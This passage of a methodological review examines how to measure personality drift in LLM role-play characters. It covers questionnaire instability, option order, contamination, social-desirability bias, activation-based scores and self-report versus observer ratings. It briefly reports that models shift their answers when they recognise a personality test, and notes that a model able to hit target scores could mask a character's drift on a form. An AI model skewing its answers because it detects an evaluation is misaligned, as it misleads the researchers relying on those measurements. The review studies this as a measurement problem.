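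A judge model then scored the answers in one of two ways. In option conversion, it turned each answer into a rating from 1 to 5, and a program calculated the trait score with the usual scoring key. In expert rating, the judge read several answers about the same trait together and scored the trait directly, so it could give more weight to the revealing answers. The researchers removed the characters' names so that the judge couldn't rely on what it already knew about them.

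They interviewed 32 characters, including some from Harry Potter and *The Big Bang Theory*, and compared the results with fan votes on the Personality Database website. A score counted as correct if it was on the same side of the midpoint as the fans' verdict. They left out traits on which the fans were divided. The table gives their Big Five results with GPT-4 as the judge. The last column converts the spread across three runs to points on the 1 to 5 scale.

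| Method | Traits correct | Whole profile correct | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character chooses an option | 63.3% | 7.3% | 0.06 |
| Character explains, then chooses | 67.1% | 9.4% | 0.20 |
| Interview, option conversion | 64.3% | 6.2% | 0.14 |
| Interview, option conversion with trait names | 72.2% | 14.6% | 0.12 |
| Interview, expert rating in batches | 76.6% | 31.2% | 0.14 |

An interview with simple option conversion did hardly better than the form. Accuracy rose when the judge could choose between labels such as "introverted" and "extroverted" instead of "disagree" and "agree", and rose again when it read the answers together. Measured against 100 human ratings for each method, GPT-4's accuracy rose in the same order, from 71% to 82% to 89%.

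The form gave the most repeatable scores but the fewest correct traits. Given the spreads in the table, a drift study that used expert ratings instead of the form would need a change about 2.4 times as large, or almost six times as many administrations to detect the same change. Expert ratings may still be the better choice if the form would miss the change altogether. But Wang and colleagues did not repeat the interview as a conversation got longer, so their results don't show which method detects drift better.

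### Five shuffled administrations

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) combines a questionnaire with two tests of behavior. A user simulator is a model that plays a particular user, often based on a record of that person's chats with an assistant. Anonymous users have no fan ratings of their personality to compare against, so the researchers compare the simulator's description of itself with its choices and stories.

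The form has 18 items from the Big Five Inventory–2, covering six facets, such as assertiveness and creative imagination, that are narrower than the Big Five traits. The simulator fills in the form five times, each time with the items in a new random order, and the researchers take the median score for each facet. This reduces the influence of item order and of a single odd run.

They also report how much the five scores varied, for 9,000 sets of five. These come from 75 well-known people and fictional characters, played by four models with five kinds of persona description:

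- The highest and lowest scores were the same in 61% of cases.
- They were no more than a third of a point apart in 78%.
- The average range was 0.22 points, and the largest was 2.67.

With three items per facet, the smallest possible change is a third of a point. The remaining 22% of cases must therefore have had an average range of about 0.74 points to produce the overall average of 0.22. For five normally distributed scores, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.3. The earlier illustration used the same value, so its noise is fairly typical of the least stable fifth of these scores. Most of the others hardly vary.

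If the scores are normally distributed, the median of five varies about 20% more than their average, so using it would raise the threshold from 0.37 to about 0.45. The median is the better choice when an occasional run goes badly wrong, which the range of 2.67 suggests can happen.

In the first of two behavioral tests, the simulator chooses between courses of action with fixed scores in 30 everyday situations. In the second, it answers 18 open questions about concrete behavior, and a judge model scores each answer three times. The table shows how well the results agree with the form, averaged over the six facets. The simulated users come from WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of real chats with assistants, with 100 users from each.

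| Comparison with the form | Well-known personas | WildChat | LMSYS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations, correlation | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Situations, concordance | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Open answers, correlation | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Open answers, concordance | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Correlation is high when personas that score high on the form also score high on the other test. Concordance also requires the scores to match, so it falls if scores on one test are higher or less spread out. For respectfulness in WildChat, the correlation between the form and the open answers was 0.79, but the concordance was only 0.43. If both sets of scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, a gap of about one point between their averages would explain the lower concordance. A researcher who used the form at the start and open questions at the end could therefore record a large change in a simulator that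 hadn't changed.

The correlations probably overstate how stable the character is, because the same model produces all three sets of answers from the same description. Zhang and colleagues found that agreement was highest (0.92) when the description named the persona and stated its traits, and lowest (0.74) when it was only raw dialogue. A model can be consistent across all three tests by using the same sentence in the description each time. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the agreement only reflected a general habit, such as giving high scores on everything, by comparing each facet with itself and with other facets across the tests. A facet agreed better with itself than with other facets in 63% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the collection.

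They also compared all three tests with fan votes for the well-known personas. The form matched the votes slightly better than the tests of behavior did, with an average correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.57 for the situations and 0.52 for the open answers. In Wang and colleagues' study, however, the form did worse than the interview. The two results are hard to compare because the models, items and measures of accuracy differ, and fans voted only on the broad traits, not the facets. The form's accuracy also depended heavily on the description, with a correlation of 0.95 when the description stated the traits and about 0.30 when it came from dialogue.

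## Why questionnaire scores can mislead

The threshold for a real change in Ruth Calder's scores accounts only for variation between repetitions of the same questionnaire. A model may give her the same agreeableness score ten times, then a different one when a researcher rewords the items. Items and answers the model has already seen also distort scores, as do habits such as giving the socially approved answer. Some of these effects can be mistaken for drift, and others can hide it.

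### Wording, order and answer labels

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 open models on the Big Five Inventory and on a 27-item questionnaire about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The models answered one item at a time, with the earlier items and answers in the context. Each model received the items in 250 random orders in one test and in 100 paraphrases in another. Most tests ran at temperature zero, so nearly all the variation came from the changes to the questionnaire.

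Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing added to the variation from reordering. Reasoning before each answer made most models less consistent, even though many became more confident in individual answers. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces a different justification each time and then gives a rating that fits it.

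How much this affects a trait score depends on whether the answers to its items shift together. The study mainly measures variation in the answers to single items. If the 0.3 is the standard deviation for a single item and the answers vary independently, the average of nine agreeableness items has a standard deviation of 0.1. If a new order shifts all nine answers in the same direction, the average's standard deviation stays at 0.3.

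The order and labels of the answer options can also change a model's answers. Sandhan and colleagues listed the options in three different orders and asked each item separately. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same rating all three times on 45% of the items, compared with 84% when nothing changed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 8% and 100%. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a test of moral dilemmas in which renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences.

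Reordering the answer options can even change the score when the meaning of the answer stays the same. *LMLPA* (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to what extent it produced text that could seem disrespectful, with five options from "always" to "never". With the options in one order, it replied that it never generates such text, and with the order reversed, it replied that it always strives to be respectful. A program that reads only the keyword would score these answers at opposite ends of the scale, so the researchers corrected the score by hand.

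The remedy is to use several wordings and option orders, with the same set at every checkpoint. Asking each item in its own copy of the conversation also removes the effect of item order, but it requires many calls to the model. Three wordings, two option orders and 44 items at four checkpoints take 1,056 calls, before any repetition. Someone also has to check that the new wordings mean the same as the old ones.

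### A trait score from activations

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose a score that depends less on wording. Like the Assistant Axis, their method uses a model's activations. It is called Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation, or PVNI, and for neuroticism it works as follows:

1. The model answers a set of open questions under three instructions: one to behave neurotically, one to avoid doing so, and a neutral one.
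2. A judge, GPT-4.1 mini, rates the answers to the first two instructions from 0 to 100 for neuroticism. The averages are s₊ and s₋.
3. A program averages the model's activations over the answers to each instruction. This gives three vectors, h₊, h₋ and h₀, where h₀ belongs to the neutral instruction.
4. The program calculates how far h₀ lies along the line from h₋ to h₊, and limits the result to values between 0 and 1:

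   c = (h₀ − h₋) · (h₊ − h₋) / |h₊ − h₋|²

5. The trait score is s₋ + c × (s₊ − s₋).

Suppose the judge gives the neurotic answers an average of 90 and the calm ones 10, and the neutral activations lie 30% of the way along the line from calm to neurotic. The neutral score is then 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 34, although the judge never rates the neutral answers.

Ma and colleagues compared PVNI with two questionnaires and with a judge's ratings of open answers, using ten sets of prompts for each method. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on a scale from 0 to 100, with the standard deviation across the ten sets:

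| Method | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 57.5 ± 9.8 | 77.5 ± 5.1 | 42.5 ± 10.4 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 85.4 ± 2.2 | 30.6 ± 8.9 |
| Open answers rated by a judge | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 95.3 ± 0.5 | 12.1 ± 3.1 |
| PVNI | 51.0 ± 1.3 | 95.8 ± 0.4 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

PVNI scores varied least for every trait in all three models tested. The comparison with the questionnaires is uneven, however, because the questionnaire prompts were new wordings of the same items, while PVNI and the open-answer method used different questions about the same trait. The comparison with open answers is fairer, and PVNI's advantage there ranges from large for extraversion to negligible for agreeableness.

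A score with a small spread can still be wrong. The four methods put Llama's neuroticism between 12 and 43, and the study has no outside standard to show which is right. The least neurotic model also differs by method, with Mistral 7B scoring lowest on both questionnaires and Llama scoring lowest on PVNI and the open answers.

Ma and colleagues claim that PVNI has lower variance, but they accept that the judge's preferences can affect the absolute scores. To use the method on Ruth, a researcher could replace the neutral instruction with her description and the conversation so far. The researcher would first have to show that the score rises when Ruth becomes more neurotic, which tests with harmless rewordings cannot do. Ma and colleagues tested three small models, mostly in single exchanges. The method also needs access to activations and took about two hours on a graphics processor for each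 model.

### Questionnaires in the training data

The Big Five Inventory and its scoring key are easy to find online, so both may be in a model's training data. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, gave 21 models five tasks to test for knowledge of four well-known questionnaires. The models had to write out an item from the questionnaire's name and the item's number, and fill in a missing keyword, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved". They also had to identify the trait an item measures, state how many points each answer option earns, and choose the answer that would produce a given score.

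The table gives the results for the Big Five Inventory. The first row shows how similar the model's version of an item is to the original, based on embeddings. The third row shows the F1 score, which is 1 when every item is matched to the right trait.

| Task | For comparison | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out the item (similarity) | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Fill in the keyword (share correct) | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
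| Name the trait (F1) | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Assign points to the options (average error) | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Hit a target score (average error) | 1.73 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

The baseline in the first row is a general description of the trait, and the average model's version of an item was barely closer to the original than that description was. GPT-5 had clearly memorized more. The missing keywords have no true chance level, so Han and colleagues use the 10th percentile of the 21 models as the baseline, though some of those models may also have seen the items. The other three baselines are the results of random guessing.

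Han and colleagues interpret the results of all five tasks as evidence of contamination, but the last three tasks don't require memory of the questionnaire. Someone who had never seen it could work out that "Is talkative" concerns extraversion and that strong agreement earns the most points. Giving models the same tasks with newly written items would separate memorization from inference. Llama 3.1 405B had an error of 2.25 when assigning points, which is worse than guessing. Reversing every scale would give a similar error of 2.4, so the model may have inferred the scoring but listed the points backwards.

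The study also does not establish whether models use this knowledge when they fill in a form normally. The risk is greatest for assigned characters, because the description implies a target score. A model that can produce any target score could rate Ruth low on agreeableness at every checkpoint, and her form would show no drift even if her lines had become cheerful.

New items prevent a model from recalling the old ones, but they have no published norms for comparison and no record of validation. Building that record takes many respondents. Rewording familiar items takes less work, but a model may still recognize the kind of test.

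### Earlier answers in the context

Sandhan and colleagues planted neutral answers and showed that models tend to copy what they answered earlier in a session. They also found that when GPT-4 Turbo could see its previous answers, the share of items it rated the same in all three option orders rose from 45% to 91%. Copying probably explains part of this increase.

Tosato and colleagues found that keeping earlier answers in the context made the four largest models in their test more consistent but the smaller ones much less consistent. One possible reason is that an odd answer near the start can influence everything after it. Sandhan and colleagues found that grouping the questionnaire items by trait considerably changed the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, while the GPT models' profiles stayed much the same.

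For a drift study, the worst case is a whole questionnaire left over from an earlier checkpoint. Suppose Ruth's agreeableness would rise from 1.75 to 3.75 if the model answered every item afresh, but it copies 80% of its old answers. Her new score is

0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × 3.75 = 2.15

A change of two points shrinks to 0.40, which is close to the limit of what five administrations can detect.

Asking each item in a separate copy of the conversation prevents the model from copying its earlier answers, though it takes many more calls. Each copy can keep the preceding dialogue and leave out only the other questionnaire items and answers. This addresses the objection by Sandhan and colleagues that tests without any history are unrealistic because users meet models in the middle of conversations. If the budget allows only a single session, the researcher can plant a few false answers at the start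 to see how readily the model copies them.

### Socially desirable answers

People tend to answer personality questions in ways that make them look good. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found a similar pattern in models that had no assigned persona. They gave each model a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, with a new session for each batch, and varied the number of items per batch. The table shows GPT-4's scores with 1 item per batch and with 20.

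| Trait | One item | 20 items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +0.77 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +0.96 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.73 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +0.77 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −0.85 |

All eight models in the study shifted in the same direction. The shift averaged 1.20 times the standard deviation among people. Between one item and ten, it was 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. (Some changes differ from the listed scores by 0.01 because of rounding.)

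Salecha and colleagues think the models respond to signs that they are taking a personality test. After seeing five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. A large batch of items also gives a model more of its own answers to copy, which could strengthen any tendency in the first few. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because telling GPT-4 that a single item came from a Big Five survey shifted its scores about as much as asking five items at once.

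Paraphrased items produced a similar shift, so the shift doesn't depend on memorized wording. Item order and temperature made little difference.

This bias is easy to mistake for drift. If researchers put more items in each prompt after fifty rounds than at the start, Ruth may appear to be turning into a friendly assistant. The effect on Ruth could differ in size from the figures for GPT-4, since many of the answers that fit her description are undesirable.

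The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. Tosato and colleagues tested newer ones, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, and found that larger models scored higher on desirable traits and lower on undesirable ones, often outside the usual human range. Those results fit a bias towards desirable answers, but because the number of items stayed the same, they could also reflect training to be helpful and polite. Varying the batch size on a current model would help to separate these explanations.

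Asking the same number of items per prompt at every checkpoint keeps this bias roughly constant but doesn't remove it, and a conversation could still make a model more or less likely to recognize the test. Items without an obviously better answer would help more, but they are hard to write for traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism.

### Agreeing with every statement

Some respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence. Lin cites a study by Sühr and colleagues in which models agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Those models would have scored as highly extraverted on a questionnaire that included only the first kind of statement.

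Reversed items are meant to expose this habit. Suppose a model adds a points to every rating. On an ordinary item with a true score of t, the result is t + a. On a reversed item, the true rating is 6 − t, the model gives 6 − t + a, and the scoring program turns that into t − a. With equal numbers of both kinds, the errors cancel. Otherwise the trait score shifts by

a × (ordinary items − reversed items) / (all items)

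If a model adds one point to every rating in the Big Five Inventory, its agreeableness score rises by only 0.11, because that scale has five ordinary items and four reversed ones. Its openness score rises by 0.60, since eight of those items are ordinary and only two are reversed. If a character becomes more likely to agree with statements as a conversation goes on, its openness will therefore appear to rise even if it is no more curious.

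When a set contains equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, a change in the average raw rating, before reversal, suggests a change in the tendency to agree. Ruth's four agreeableness items were balanced in this way, and her raw ratings averaged 3.25 both before the conversation and after fifty rounds. Acquiescence therefore can't explain the rise in her agreeableness score from 1.75 to 3.75.

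To test whether acquiescence could account for GPT-4's shift, Salecha and colleagues compared ordinary items with reversed ones. The average change was 0.76 points when all the items were ordinary and 0.37 when all were reversed. They conclude that acquiescence explains part of the shift at most. If acquiescence were the main reason for the difference, the change on the standard questionnaire, which mixes the two kinds of item, should have fallen between those values, but it was 0.81. The reversed items also contained negations, which models may handle differently.

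Opposites such as "talkative" and "quiet" avoid that problem, because neither needs the word "not". Writing a good opposite for every item takes work, and a balanced questionnaire is often longer than the original.

### Why items can agree when forms do not

Salecha and colleagues found a Cronbach's alpha above 0.8 for each trait in the models they tested, but GPT-4's scores shifted by more than a human standard deviation when the number of items changed. Both can be true because alpha rises whenever answers to a questionnaire's items vary together, whether the cause is the character's personality or the wording of the instructions.

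A simple model shows how large the gap can be. Let T be the variance of the characters' true trait scores. Let F be the variance of the shifts that a particular form causes, where each shift affects all the items but differs from one character to the next. E is the random variance of a single item, and k is the number of items. Then

alpha = (T + F) / (T + F + E/k)

correlation between two forms = T / (T + F + E/k)

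With nine items and all three variances equal to 1, alpha is 2/2.11, or 0.95, while the correlation between forms is 1/2.11, or 0.47. They differ because the form's own effect counts as consistency in alpha but as error in the correlation. If a form instead shifts every character's score by the same amount, even the correlation stays high, and only comparing the actual scores will reveal the problem.

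Sandhan and colleagues found that letting GPT-4 Turbo see its earlier answers doubled its agreement across option orders but reduced its agreement across three versions of the instructions from 53% to 33%. This result is consistent with the explanation above, and the drop is also consistent with Lin's suspicion that a model writes one coherent story for each form.

Lin adds that training models to be agreeable can make them endorse almost every desirable item. The five traits then merge into one general factor, which inflates alpha. Salecha and colleagues report an alpha above 0.93 for all 100 items together, but this is weak evidence of a general factor because alpha also rises with the number of items. With 100 items, an average correlation of only 0.12 between them is enough to reach 0.93. Testing every character on a second form is more informative than a high alpha, though it doubles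 the number of answers to collect.

### Do human questionnaires measure anything in a model?

The best-known defense of personality tests for models is a 2025 study by Serapio-García and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Sandhan and colleagues, it covered 18 models and found strong reliability and validity. Salecha and colleagues credit an earlier version with showing that questionnaire scores correlate with the models' performance when they generate text. Scores that were only noise shouldn't predict anything outside the questionnaire. Tosato and colleagues accept that the study found reliability comparable to that of human tests, but only with certain prompts.

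*Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that reliability improved with model size across three versions of Google's Flan-PaLM. It also describes a test by Huang and colleagues that used 2,500 combinations of instructions, item wording, language, answer labels and order. Sandhan and colleagues cite that test as evidence that scores are largely robust to such changes, but much of what they and Tosato and colleagues found contradicts this. The studies used different models and measures, so both results could be right for the conditions tested.

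Critics also have evidence that scores are unstable. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that models were less stable than people when they repeated a test or received the same items in three phrasings. To test whether the human subject matter of the items caused the instability, Tosato and colleagues rewrote items for language models, changing "Is depressed, blue", for example, to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied just as much, so unsuitable items are probably not the main cause.

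The deeper objection is that even perfectly stable scores would not establish what the questionnaire measures. Lin draws on a theory of validity by Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. A model can agree with "I worry about the future", but human anxiety involves a lasting self and a body that can be harmed, and no one has established that models have either.

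*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) shows that repeatable scores can be inaccurate. Models playing patients filled in a standard questionnaire about eating disorders. For five of the six models, the standard deviation across separate conversations averaged only 2% to 4% of the mean score, and 30% of the combinations of item and condition produced exactly the same answer in all 50 runs. Yet the patients' scores were higher than the published values for the cases. Characters described as healthy scored near the bottom of the scale, so the scores distinguished patients from healthy people but exaggerated how ill the patients were. Scores that were repeatable at the start of a conversation could also change later, rising over nine exchanges of neutral conversation in four of the five models tested this way.

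*PTCBENCH* (2026) also found, without assigning characters, that repeated tests under neutral conditions gave nearly the same scores, but that describing a different location or event changed them. In AutoGen, a framework for building agents from language models, conscientiousness fell by almost 20 points in several locations. Critics can call this a failure to measure a stable trait, but defenders can reply that people also behave differently at work and at a party.

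Part of the dispute arises because researchers want the scores to support different claims. To measure drift in Ruth, her score must change when her portrayal changes and stay the same when only the test's wording does. The model doesn't need feelings or a personality of its own for this. Researchers can test this more directly than psychologists can with people, because they can rewrite the character. They could describe five versions of Ruth, from hostile to warm, and give each one several forms of the questionnaire. If the scores follow the descriptions and hardly differ between forms, the questionnaire can at least distinguish between assigned characters. The answers might still only repeat the descriptions, so the researchers would also have to compare the scores with how each Ruth behaves.

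## When self-reports and observers disagree

To compare a character's questionnaire answers with its behavior, researchers need two scores from the same conversation, preferably on the same scale. Clinical psychologists already have tests that provide such pairs of scores, because patients and the people around them often describe the same symptoms differently. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) used one such test, the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales, which has parallel forms for the person and for an observer. Their main measure was a 12-item index that runs from 0 to 36.

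### Two scores for one conversation

Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, played an adult with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or answered without a persona. Each persona description had three versions meant to be equivalent. One was ordinary prose, another reworded and reordered the same content, and the third gave numerical ratings such as "Inattention (6/7)".

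In the first experiment, the model described a typical workday in a single reply and filled in the self-report form. Claude, GPT 5.1 and Gemini, as judges, then filled in the observer form without seeing the persona description. Across 3,473 narratives, the high-intensity characters averaged 29.0 on the self-report and 20.0 on the observer form.

The second experiment had 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each. The partner was instructed to ask simple, open questions and offer no opinions. Both forms were due after turns 6, 12 and 18.

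| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observer, turn 6 | Observer, turn 12 | Observer, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The high-intensity characters' observer scores fell by a fifth while their self-reports stayed the same. The decline may have started before turn 6, since the same characters averaged 20.0 in the single narratives. However, a narrative and six turns of conversation are different material.

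The bottom row helps to interpret the others because models without a persona gave themselves about 15 points, although the judges found almost no symptoms in what they wrote. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between questionnaires and behavior. The largest gap, 47.5 percentage points, was for impulsiveness driven by negative emotion, which models often reported more strongly than they showed in concrete scenarios.

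If the moderate characters had reverted completely to the default assistant, their self-reports would have fallen by only about 2 points, while their observer ratings would have fallen by about 12. Their steady self-report score of 16.8 is therefore weak evidence that the persona survived. The high-intensity characters are a better test, because a return to the default would have lowered their self-reports by about 13 points. For the low-intensity characters, a return to the default would have raised self-reports by 14 points but observer ratings by little more than a point, so the change would have been hard to detect from observer ratings.

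### What the variance shares hide

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the experiment contributed to the variation in scores, using the model

score = overall mean + persona + model + prompt + conversation + turn + remainder

| Source of variation | Self-report | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 90.8% | 80.3% |
| Conversation | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Model | 0.4% | 4.0% |
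| Prompt wording | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Turn | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Remainder | 2.6% | 6.9% |

The researchers conclude that stability generalizes across models and prompts. But the persona's share is large partly because they chose very different personas, with 27 points between low and high on the self-report. If they had tested only high-intensity characters, the other shares would have been much larger.

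The 1.3% for turn also understates the drift. The formula has one turn effect for all personas, so it averages the 3.5-point fall in the high-intensity characters with the slight rises in the low-intensity and default conditions. The average fall is only about 1.7 points, and most of the difference between personas goes into the remainder.

Prompt wording has a small share for a similar reason, as its effects on moderate and high-intensity characters partly cancel out. At turn 6, moderate characters rated themselves 12.5 with the numerical description and 19.5 with the reworded prose, while high-intensity characters rated themselves 29.9 and 27.8, respectively. The moderate versions also aren't really equivalent, because only the numerical one calls the symptoms "mild" and the person "generally functional". Still, with all three wordings, the self-reports hardly moved, while the observer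 ratings of high-intensity and moderate characters fell, so the main result did not depend on the wording.

The models differed much more in how their observer ratings changed than in how their self-reports did. These are the results for the high-intensity characters:

| Model | Observer, turn 6 | Observer, turn 18 | Change in observer rating | Change in self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.7 | 18.4 | −1.3 | +0.4 |
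| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3 | 18.7 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.0 | 11.9 | −3.1 | −0.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 15.9 | 12.4 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.6 | 11.8 | −4.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT 5.1 | 17.5 | 12.0 | −5.5 | +0.2 |

The paper's text describes Claude as the steadiest model, but its table shows that Gemini declined slightly less. At turn 6, DeepSeek had the highest self-report of the seven models (31.6) and the lowest observer rating. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would have concluded that DeepSeek played the symptoms most strongly.

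### Whether the behavior faded

The most obvious explanation for the drop in ratings is that the characters gradually stopped behaving as described. The judges may instead have treated longer texts differently, or the conversation may have moved on to subjects where symptoms rarely come up.

At each checkpoint, the judges read all the turns so far, so the rating at turn 18 still covers the first six turns. If a judge's rating is roughly an average over the turns, the last six alone would have scored

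3 × 14.0 − 2 × 15.3 = 11.4

On that assumption, the true fall was about 6 points rather than the published 3.5. But a judge may not average this way. It might, for example, give a missed deadline less weight in a long text than in a short one, and then part of the fall would come from length alone.

The judges also agreed less as the conversations went on. Their intraclass correlation fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.75 at turn 12 and 0.69 at turn 18. Part of this drop occurred because the characters' scores moved closer together, which lowers the correlation even if the judges disagree no more than before. The published means and standard deviations imply that this effect alone would lower it from 0.83 to about 0.78. The rest of the drop suggests that the judges did disagree more, though the 95% confidence interval at turn 18 is wide (0.32 to 0.84).

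GPT 5.1 was a much stricter judge than the other two, especially in conversations. It gave the high-intensity characters an average of 16.2 for the single narratives and 10.0 for the conversations, while Claude gave them 22.3 and 19.0. The conversation averages combine all three checkpoints, so they don't show whether every judge's scores fell from turn 6 to turn 18.

Human ratings could have helped to settle this, but they covered only 20 of the single narratives. Five psychologists rated them without knowing the personas, and their average ratings matched the judges' closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.99). This is good evidence that the judges can distinguish strong symptoms from weak ones in a short text, but it doesn't show that they apply the same standard to 18 turns as to six.

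Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the characters may have had fewer opportunities to show symptoms in later turns, perhaps partly because their conversation partner was neutral. But neither a lack of opportunity nor accumulated text is likely to explain the whole decline. Leins and colleagues' judges rated only the latest passage and still recorded a decline, which slowed when the model received its description again. Some of the fading in *Stable Personas* is therefore probably real, but 3.5 points is not a reliable estimate of its size.

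### How much a task reveals

The effect of opportunity is easier to see when the same persona performs different tasks. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave each persona five: a survey, an essay, a social media post, a single open question, and an open question with one follow-up. The personas were happy or sad, had one of six occupations or one of four political positions, or combined high and low levels of the Big Five traits. (The title refers to Qwen2.5 32B, which made every occupation seem extroverted except the economist.)

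The surveys had their own scoring keys. GPT-4o labeled the other texts, for example as agreeable or antagonistic, and its labels had a kappa of 0.68 with manual labels for 100 examples. The researchers measured consistency as entropy, which is 0 when every response gets the same label and 1 when the labels are evenly spread:

H = −Σ P(x) × log P(x) / log n

Here P(x) is the share of responses with label x, and n is the number of possible labels. If a judge labels eight of Ruth Calder's replies antagonistic and two agreeable, the entropy is 0.72. When GPT-4o's label was uncertain, Reusens and colleagues treated the response as neutral and, in effect, split it evenly among the possible labels. Six antagonistic replies and four neutral ones therefore also give 0.72, so the score doesn't show whether Ruth was sometimes friendly or sometimes revealed nothing about her temper.

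They then ranked the tasks by consistency across five open models. The average ranks for the assigned traits, where 5 is the most consistent, were:

| Task | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Social media post | 4.10 |
| Survey | 3.50 |
| Essay | 3.45 |
| Question with a follow-up | 2.40 |
| Single question | 1.55 |

Reusens and colleagues attribute the low ranks of the two chat tasks to characters having few opportunities to show their traits. A character's politics, for instance, rarely come up when someone asks about its taste in music. In both chat tasks, traits specified in the persona were not significantly more consistent than traits left open (p = 0.10 and 0.09).

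The self-report survey ranked below the posts and about level with the essays, both of which GPT-4o had labeled, so observer ratings are not always less consistent than self-reports. A gap between a questionnaire and a conversation may therefore partly reflect how little the conversation reveals. The study doesn't measure drift, however, because its longest conversations had only two replies by the character.

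### Answers taken from the description

The self-reports in *Stable Personas* may have been stable simply because the model still had its persona description when it filled in the form. It could therefore base its answers on the description rather than on its behavior in the conversation.

The numerical descriptions make it possible to check this. They rate inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity at 1, 3 or 6 out of 7. Converted to the questionnaire's range, these become 0, 12 and 30:

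| Rating in the description | Converted to 0–36 | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observer, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 of 7 | 12 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.8 |
| 6 of 7 | 30 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 14.6 |

The self-reports are almost exactly what a model would produce by converting one scale to the other. The match was less close in the single narratives, where the moderate characters averaged 15.1, so this is strong circumstantial evidence of conversion rather than proof. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the model had direct access to the description when it produced the self-reports, while the judges had to infer the persona. They compare this to the way people with ADHD know about inner states that others can't see. The comparison is weaker for a character in a conversation, because the model may have no record of an inner state apart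 from the description and the text so far.

A better test would remove the description but keep the conversation. Fraile Navarro (2026) ran this test in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* after a real failure. An agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as someone else and claimed it couldn't message its user on Discord, the chat service they were using at the time. The software had supplied Paul's description only when the session began, so on later turns the conversation history was intact but the system prompt no longer mentioned Paul.

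To reproduce the failure, Fraile Navarro ran some sessions with the description present on every turn and others with it present only on the first. The agent then received between 1 and 15 automated messages, called heartbeats, that told it to check whether anything needed doing. The agent failed if, when a person next wrote to it, it replied with the heartbeat's standard acknowledgment, did not recognize the chat channel, or treated Paul as someone else. It failed in 37 of the 40 sessions with the description only on the first turn and in none of the 20 with it on every turn. More heartbeats did not make failure more likely.

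The conversation before the question also mattered. In 20 sessions where the agent had a conversation rich in details about Paul before the description disappeared, it never treated Paul as someone else. But an agent can avoid that mistake and still have lost the persona. In another experiment, where the user's message no longer addressed Paul by name, none of the ten agents showed obvious confusion, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when they were then asked directly.

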